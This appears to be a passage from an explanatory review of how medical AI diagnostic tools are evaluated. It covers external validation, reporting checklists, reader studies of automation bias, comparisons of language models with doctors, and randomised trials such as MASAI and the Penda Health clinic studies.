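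Suleman and colleagues found a median AUC loss of about 0.03, but in only six studies. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more. The usual loss may therefore be modest, but a hospital cannot tell from the developers' own test whether the product it bought will have a much larger one.

Performance may fall more on harder tasks. *DINO-MX* (2025) describes the external validation of a COVID-19 model built on 1,286 CT scans from several centres. The overlap between the model's outline of infected lung and the reference outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.76 to 0.59, while the overlap for the lungs as a whole stayed at 0.97.

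Newer comparisons with clinicians are mixed. For aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* (2026) pooled four studies with 13 clinicians. On outside data, the models had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%, against 79% and 92% for the clinicians. Because dissection kills quickly, catching more cases would justify a few more false alarms. *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning* (2025) estimates that among 1,000 lesions, 100 of them cancerous, software would find 90 cancers and experts 88, but software would also raise 38 more false alarms. The reviewers rated that evidence as low certainty, and none of the studies was at low risk of bias.

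### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on huge numbers of images, often without diagnoses attached, and adapt it to a particular task with far fewer labelled cases. Training on images from many hospitals could in principle make a model less dependent on any one hospital's practices.

Pretraining has not stopped models from encoding which hospital an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment with UNI, a foundation model for microscope images of tissue. Before adaptation, the model's internal features identified the hospital with an AUC of 0.948. After researchers trained it to discard that information, the AUC fell to 0.579, close to chance. According to the review, this can also discard clinically useful information, for instance if one hospital treats sicker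 patients. A second method reduced variation between scanners by about two-thirds and slightly improved the detection of a gene mutation, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

A model can also carry information about the hospital without using it in its diagnoses. To check whether a model uses this information, the review suggests altering the suspected cue, scanning the same patient on two machines, and testing at outside sites. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), which uses 17 public datasets, attributes the failures of brain MRI models on new data to differences in how they encode image content from each dataset.

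*nnFoundation* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its developers sent pretrained models for 3D scans to outside hospitals and companies, which trained and tested them on their own data without sharing it with the developers. The pretrained models outperformed models trained from scratch, most clearly at sites with few labelled cases. But each partner retrained the model locally, which a hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot do. The experiment therefore supports pretraining as a way to build local models, but provides much less evidence about whether one fixed model will work everywhere.

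### Guidelines for reporting and judging these studies

Journals and research groups have written checklists to help readers spot these problems. Three of the four below list what authors should report, and the fourth, PROBAST+AI, helps reviewers judge whether a study is biased.

| Guideline | Covers | Examples of what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Who labelled the data and how experienced they were; whether the researchers fixed the threshold in advance; how external data differ from the training data |
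| TRIPOD+AI | Models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome | How the researchers handled missing data; whether predicted risks matched actual ones; what they did about fairness |
| PROBAST+AI | Risk of bias in prediction models | Whether each input would be available when a clinician uses the model; whether the sample was large enough; whether test data leaked into training |
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | Patients' characteristics in each part of the data; the reason for the sample size; external testing |

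Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to the 2015 STARD checklist after consulting more than 240 people. The 2024 *TRIPOD+AI statement* has 27 items and replaces a 2015 version. PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 on model development and 18 on model evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it.

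Problems with a model's inputs are easy to overlook in tests on stored data. For example, a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records might use an order for antibiotics as an input. It would perform very well on stored data, where the order is already in the record, but it would be useless at the bedside because the doctor who placed the order already suspected an infection.

Studies only partly follow reporting checklists. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored 325 studies against the CLAIM checklist and found an average of 19.8 out of 38 points for methods, though scores rose over time. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, on gum disease around dental implants, found compliance between 67.5% and 82.5%, but none of the studies it reviewed did external validation or reported patients' characteristics for each part of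 the data, the items that matter most to a hospital.

One team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* gives the paper section for most items but leaves the entries for sample size, error and bias analysis, registration and study protocol blank. This is only one example, but readers can see from the blanks where to look. Missing details also make bias hard to judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older version of PROBAST, partly because many papers omitted details such as safeguards against leakage, so the new version would mostly have recorded missing information.

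*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) notes that STARD-AI's length may discourage authors from using it and that its effect depends on whether journals and regulators adopt it.

### Why regulators accept stored data

Regulators accept retrospective tests for many products partly because prospective studies are slow. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, a prospective study has to enrol about 20,000 women to find 100 cancers. An archive can supply 100 cases at once, along with enough rare tumours and images from unusual scanners to show whether the software handles them. A company can also test each new version on the same cases, which makes a change control plan workable.

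A well-designed test with independent sites and a sound reference standard can establish how accurately the software reads a given type of scan from a given type of patient. That may be enough for a triage tool that only reorders the queue, since a radiologist still reads every scan. The test matters much more when no clinician checks the result, as with IDx-DR, for which the FDA relied on a prospective trial.

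A regulator can also learn more from a bad result on outside data than from a good one. If a model's AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.70 at a second hospital, the regulator can conclude without a trial that it is not ready. If the AUC holds up, the model may be detecting the disease or relying on a shortcut that works at both hospitals, and the regulator has to look at the cases to find out which. Even then, stored scans don't show what a radiologist would have done after seeing the software's output, so the FDA typically wants a reader study for software that advises a clinician.

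## Experiments with doctors and patients on set cases

A reader study tests software together with clinicians, because the value of software that advises radiologists depends on how they use its output. Like a retrospective test, it uses old cases with known answers.

### How a reader study works

Researchers first collect the cases, usually with a larger share of sick patients than doctors would see in practice. In the most common design, every reader judges every case twice, once with the software and once without. A break of several weeks between the two, called a washout, gives readers time to forget the cases. Ideally, half the readers start with the software and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

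Many studies depart from this plan. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists first read them without AI, then read them again with a commercial AI system after a six-week break. Because the reading with AI always came second, any improvement from practice would make the AI seem more helpful than it was.

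In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, looked at a language model's suggestions, and answered the same cases again later the same day. This design shows how often advice changes a doctor's mind. But because these doctors had already chosen an answer, they may have been less likely to be swayed by bad advice than doctors who see the software's answer first.

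A reader study directly measures how many more cases doctors find when they use the software, which a test of the software alone cannot show. Suppose software finds 90 of 100 cancers and radiologists find 85. The software can add at most 5 if the 10 it misses are all among the 15 the radiologists miss, and up to 15 if the two miss entirely different cancers. How many the radiologists gain depends on whether they believe the software. A reader study can also measure how many false alarms they accept and how long they take.

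### Why readers and cases both add uncertainty

Some radiologists gain more from software than others, and software makes more difference on some scans than on others. A reader study samples both, so its result would change with different radiologists as well as with different scans. Statisticians handle this with a multi-reader, multi-case analysis. In simplified form, the variance of the average gain is:

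Variance = *r*² / *R* + *c*² / *C* + *e*² / (*R* × *C*)

Here *R* is the number of readers and *C* the number of cases. The standard deviation of the gain is *r* between readers and *c* between cases, and *e* is the remaining noise in each pair of readings.

Suppose 10 radiologists each read the same 200 scans, and *r* is 6 percentage points, *c* is 30 and *e* is 50. The margin of error on the average gain is then about 6 points either way. An analyst who treated the 2,000 pairs of readings as independent would calculate a margin of only 2.6 points, and would mistake a measured gain of 4 points for solid evidence of improvement. With 10 radiologists, the margin cannot fall below about 3.7 points however many scans the company adds from its archive, so it has to recruit more radiologists to get a margin smaller than that.

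### Radiologists who gained, and radiologists who lost

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists. Clinical histories helped the radiologists, but the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, as *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also notes in its reanalysis of the data.

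Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined how the effect of AI assistance varied among individual radiologists. They analysed readings by 140 radiologists of 324 patient cases, covering 15 types of finding. Of these radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with AI and a different 30 without it, and the other 33 read the same 60 cases under every condition. For each finding, a radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured its distance from the reference probability.

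Across all findings, the effect of AI ranged from a gain of 1.4 points for one radiologist to a loss of 1.3 for another. These effects look small partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays, which makes them easy to rule out. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 8.9.

A hospital might want to give the software only to the radiologists it would help, but years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either. Yu and colleagues found no significant relationship between a radiologist's skill and the gain from AI when they measured the two on separate sets of cases. A relationship appeared when they used the same cases for both, but it was a statistical artefact, because someone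 who has an unlucky run on one set of X-rays will usually do better on a second attempt, with or without help.

The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, they got worse by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, occurring in 371 readings compared with more than 176,000 in the accurate group. But the results show that radiologists often failed to recognise a badly wrong prediction.

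Pooled results for other kinds of scan are also modest. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on a layered form of mammography, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, also a meta-analysis, found that junior doctors with AI still performed worse than senior doctors with AI after adjustment for the type of scan.

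### When the suggestion is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer when they should question it, by planting wrong answers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that a new AI system would help them read 50 mammograms, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves, using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

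| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions, so the table only compares scores with correct and incorrect suggestions. Some of the drop may be because correct suggestions raised the scores in the first column. Still, very experienced radiologists, who do this for a living, were right on fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

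Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. Each group probably had only three readers, so one unusually trusting or sceptical expert could have changed the result.

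Warning clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

Some clinicians instead reject good advice, which five radiology societies call algorithmic aversion in their statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. The same radiologist can make both this error and the one Dratsch found. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, sees an AI estimate of 90%, and settles on 45%. The radiologist raised the estimate too little if the AI is right, but should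 not have raised it at all if the AI is wrong. Telling doctors to trust AI more, or less, would fix one error and worsen the other.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee doctors wrong estimates of breast cancer risk and counted a response as automation bias if it matched the wrong estimate. Some trainees might have made the same mistake on their own, so a count like this needs an unaided comparison to show how many of the errors the software caused.

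### Doctors with a language model

Language models can discuss a whole case, so researchers test them on written descriptions of patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. Doctors had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored the final diagnosis and the reasoning, including which findings counted for and against each possibility. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

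The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for it, while the doctors had to work out their own. Most doctors using such a tool would also have to work out their own prompts.

*The virtual reference radiologist* found a similarly small gain in image reading. Radiologists included the right answer among their top three diagnoses in 181 of 240 readings without AI and 188 of 240 with it. The difference was not statistically significant, even though radiologists always did the aided session second, some without a break.

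A later experiment suggests that the way doctors work with the model can matter. For *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, against 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from the assisted doctors, so there was no sign that their judgement added anything to the AI's.

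### Stronger models and harder cases

Since Goh's experiment, newer models have outperformed doctors on more realistic material. A study published in Science in April 2026 used records of actual patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers graded diagnoses at three moments, from the patient's arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's o1. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

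Deciding what to ask a patient is harder than reading a finished record. Microsoft tested this skill in a study of its system MAI-DxO, also published in Science in October 2026. The system has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. The study used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or an AI started with a short summary and had to request all other findings from a second model. The researchers also added up the cost of the medical tests.

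MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more ordinary cases from emergency admissions, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Its work-ups cost less than the doctors', according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

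The gap on the journal's cases overstates what a hospital would gain, because the doctors were generalists. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult patients. Published cases may also have been in a model's training data. The first objection applies less to the emergency cases, since generalists do see such patients. The AI still led by 33 points on those cases.

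Both Science studies compared AI against doctors, so their main figures don't show how well a doctor would do using MAI-DxO or o1. Goh's result suggests that the doctor might not do as well as the model alone.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The gap between a model's knowledge and what people get out of it is much wider for patients than for doctors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they were the patient in medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had prepared. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

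When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios to the models directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the group using their own sources.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. People often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the model sometimes gave misleading information back (Nature Asia, 2026). Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

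The three models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions before answering. But more medical knowledge alone would not close the gap, because the models could already identify the conditions. A newer chatbot would need to draw out important symptoms from people who do not realize those symptoms matter. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real users in testing this, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated conversations did not predict real users' failures.

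### Does a human in the loop make the system safe?

Regulators often treat a clinician's review as a safeguard and usually set lower requirements for software that advises a doctor than for software that acts alone.

There are good reasons for human review. People and software make different mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's. Doctors can also know things that the software does not, as the benefit of clinical histories in Agarwal's experiment suggests. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that radiologists improved with AI support and that an AI agent improved with a radiologist's support, as supporters of human review would predict. The paper also estimates that AI support was equivalent to a median of six extra years of experience for each radiologist, but this is an extrapolation from an experiment.

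Whether a doctor using the AI does better than the AI alone depends on how often the doctor rejects correct advice. The figures below are invented, for a doctor who gets 75 of 100 cases right without the AI.

| Of 100 cases | With a good model | With a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 70 | 74 |
| Only the AI is right | 20 | 23 |
| Only the doctor is right | 5 | 1 |
| Neither is right | 5 | 2 |
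| The AI alone gets right | 90 | 97 |

These figures assume that the doctor never abandons a correct answer. To match the good model's score of 90, the doctor must accept its advice in 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right. If the doctor accepts it in only half of those cases, the pair gets 85 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI. With the stronger model, the doctor must accept the advice in 22 of 23 such cases to match the AI's score of 97. As the model improves, the doctor has fewer errors to catch, and each needless override does more harm.

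A doctor who accepts everything the AI suggests will match its accuracy but catch none of its errors. To add safety, the doctor has to recognise the cases in which the AI is wrong, and the experiments on wrong suggestions show that even experts are bad at this. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, it would usually be better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist read it with AI help. That would need a reliable way to decide which cases the AI should handle alone, which would be hard to validate.

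I think this evidence contradicts the general rule that a human in the loop makes a system safe. A particular group of clinicians may still catch a particular product's errors, and the maker can test this by showing them errors the product typically makes. Safety also depends on more than average accuracy. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average score could still be worth having if they stop the few errors that would kill someone, so reader studies should report results for those cases separately.

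### What set cases leave out

A doctor in an experiment usually has a complete file, few interruptions and no consequences for being wrong. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Time pressure in a clinic probably makes doctors rely on software more, so the experiments may understate automation bias. But they may overstate it if fear of missing a cancer makes doctors check more carefully in a clinic.

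The mix of cases matters too. When half of the mammograms show cancer, radiologists may look harder than in screening, where almost every scan is normal. Dratsch's readers saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases. A good product would be wrong much less often, and its users might check it less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) report in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the lung clots an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. An experiment of a few sessions cannot detect such a slow change.

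Missing information is the hardest thing to simulate. MAI-DxO's gatekeeper answers every question immediately, whereas a confused patient may not remember which drugs they take, and a scan may have to wait until morning. Records of real emergency patients keep some of these gaps, but a nurse or doctor has already decided what to write down. Microsoft's researchers and Beth Israel next plan to test whether the system can triage patients in emergency department waiting rooms.

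## Prospective studies and randomised trials

A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, so researchers have to deal with problems that are absent from the archived cases in a reader study. Some photographs are too blurred to analyse. Some people decline to take part, and they may be sicker or healthier than those who agree. Some participants never return for the test that would show whether the software was right. If doctors can see the software's output, it also changes what they do next. They biopsy the patients it flags but usually not those it clears, so the cases it misses can go undetected.

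A prospective accuracy study compares the software's answer with a reference standard in every participant. A randomised trial compares groups formed by chance, one with the software and one without, so any large difference in their results is probably due to the software. The trial may still measure only accuracy, for example by counting the cancers found in each group. Finding more cancers helps patients only if doctors act on the findings, patients accept treatment, and early treatment works better than late treatment. A trial that measures deaths, symptoms or hospital admissions tests all these steps together.

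### The retinal system in primary care

The main evidence for IDx-DR, the autonomous system for diabetic eye disease, was a prospective accuracy study, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at 10 US primary care practices. The system's maker paid for the study, and an outside contractor held the software and results so that the company could not alter them.

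The clinics' staff, who had never photographed an eye, got four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software judged within seconds whether the image quality was good enough. After three failed attempts, the staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic photographs, and three expert readers in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. Neither the clinics nor the readers saw the software's results, so the results did not affect anyone's care.

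The researchers had set the software's threshold and their performance targets in advance. Sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7%, against 82.5%. The formal statistical tests were less demanding than these targets and required only evidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target.

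The sensitivity figure leaves out 33 (4%) of the 852 people with a complete reference grading, because they had no photograph that the software could analyse. Ten of the 33 had the disease. If a clinic sent all 33 home, it would catch 173 of 208 patients with the disease, or 83%. If it referred them all to an eye specialist, it would catch all 10 but refer the other 23 unnecessarily. Another 40 participants had no complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 80.7% by assuming that the software was wrong about all 40.

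An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. A buyer who relied on that figure would have expected the software to miss 3 in 100 patients with the disease, but it missed about 13. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the reference standard, since the stereoscopic photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's own images. Novice photographers and less carefully selected patients probably contributed too.

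The study did not measure whether anyone kept their sight, but doctors know that finding diabetic eye disease early helps prevent blindness. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, so the main remaining question is whether the software gets more people examined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the ACCESS randomised trial, in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Together, these findings are reasonable grounds for using the software without a trial that counts cases of blindness, provided that the people it flags then get treatment.

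### MASAI and breast cancer screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of those readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

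The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing cancers that were not yet visible at screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
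| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Standard reading requires 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, so a 44% cut leaves about 1,120. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

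MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new method was not much worse than the old one. This design suits a method that saves labour, since a health service might adopt it even if it found no more cancers. No trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the researchers decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard one.

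The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The worst plausible case was therefore an 18% increase, just inside the 20% margin. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The choice of margin is a judgement. At Swedish rates, a 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

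Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light after the follow-up period, or never. Women whose cancers would have appeared later gain from earlier treatment, while the others have surgery or radiotherapy for a disease that would not have harmed them. The higher sensitivity does not show how many of the extra cancers were harmless, because sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and a harmless cancer raises it as much as a dangerous one.

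The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think the extra detection is a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to matter than those confined to the milk ducts, but the next screening round would be a better test. If the standard group then has more cancers than the AI group, AI had mostly found the extra cancers earlier.

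Randomisation gives MASAI an advantage over studies of routine screening, such as the German *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. MASAI's findings on workload apply only where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist does, so the same method would save little time there.

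### Polyps and other growths found by endoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Detection software analyses the live video and marks possible polyps. Researchers usually assign patients at random to an examination with or without the software, then compare how many patients in each group had at least one precancerous polyp. Testing both methods on the same patient is harder than with a stored scan, because the doctor removes the polyps found in the first examination.

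*Augmentation or erosion?* ranks colonoscopy with breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. The best count of trials, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), covers gastroenterology as a whole. It includes 37 trials in that field, all of software that assists a doctor by analysing video. In 28 of them, the software significantly improved the main result, which in all but one trial was a measure of detection or accuracy. Four groups, three of them companies, ran 24 of the 37 trials. Of the 32 trials that measured time, 12 found that procedures took longer with AI and two found that they took less time.

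Trials in which software helps doctors find more polyps do not show that fewer people get bowel cancer. Doctors remove polyps to prevent cancer, so finding more of them should help. But if the extra polyps are mostly tiny ones that would never have become dangerous, patients get more removals and follow-up examinations for little gain. A trial that counted cancers would need many thousands of patients and years of follow-up. Short trials also cannot detect a gradual loss of skill among doctors who get used to the software.

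Trials of stomach endoscopy show how much results can depend on trial size and the reference standard. *Endoscopic Diagnosis of Chronic Atrophic Gastritis and Early Gastric Cancer* describes a single-centre trial in which doctors examined each patient twice and AI reduced the share of missed growths from 27.3% to 6.1%. The largest trial, with 29,514 patients at 24 hospitals, found cancerous or precancerous growths in 1.42% of patients with AI and 1.25% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Before expert pathologists re-examined the tissue samples, the figures had been 4.06% and 3.57%, and the difference had been statistically significant.

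### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Language models have now been tested in the same sequence, first on written cases, then in live care, and then in a randomised trial with patient outcomes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records. GPT-4o checks the clinician's notes at several points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red response. Green means no concern, yellow gives advice that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, provide most of the care.

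In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which the primary care provider Penda gave an AI decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The trial covered almost 40,000 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, which makes the GPT-4o model used in the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

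The improvement also depended on getting clinicians to act on the tool's warnings. In the first month, they often left red warnings unresolved, and the fall in diagnostic errors was small enough to be due to chance. Managers then coached them and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%. In the comparison group, where the tool ran in the background without showing its output, the share would have been 40%.

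These results call for caution because the reviewers saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to record missing details can improve the notes more than the care. Patients' own reports also did not differ significantly between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Penda had this information for fewer than 40% of visits.

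A second trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks and lost track of 90. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

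Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. However, patients were unevenly spread across clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot rule out a small one. The direction of the effect also reversed after adjustment, which is another reason to be cautious about the estimate.

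The notes improved again, and experts more often rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as appropriate. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%. This time clinicians had no new incentives to use the tool, so the trial reflects ordinary use more than the tool's potential.

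The 14-day limit may also hide some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer, Njeri, who says the tool helped her catch a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, but missing it might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. This single case cannot show how often the tool helps.

Serious harm was too rare to compare between the groups. Only 31 patients in the analysis died or went into hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The researchers cite a calculation that detecting modest differences in such events would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

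### How many trials measure what happens to patients

Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice published between 2018 and November 2023. Of these, 37 were in gastroenterology, 11 in radiology, and five each in surgery and cardiology. In 46 trials, the main outcome was a measure of detection or accuracy. Only 15 focused on patients' behaviour or symptoms, and 18 on how well care was managed, such as how long blood sugar stayed within the target range.

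In 70 of the 86 trials (81%), the main result favoured AI. That share is probably too high, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. Most trials were also small, with a median of 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 took place at a single centre. The number of trials depends on what reviewers count as AI in clinical practice. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, which searched up to January 2026 with different criteria, included 54 trials, 40 of them positive.

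Heart disease is one of the few areas with some evidence on serious events. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 randomised trials. When they pooled trials of software that analyses heart images and advises doctors, patients in the AI groups had 26% fewer major cardiovascular events (confidence interval 4% to 42% fewer), a measure that typically combines heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The reviewers rated the certainty of their pooled evidence as low or very low, partly because of weaknesses in how researchers ran the trials.

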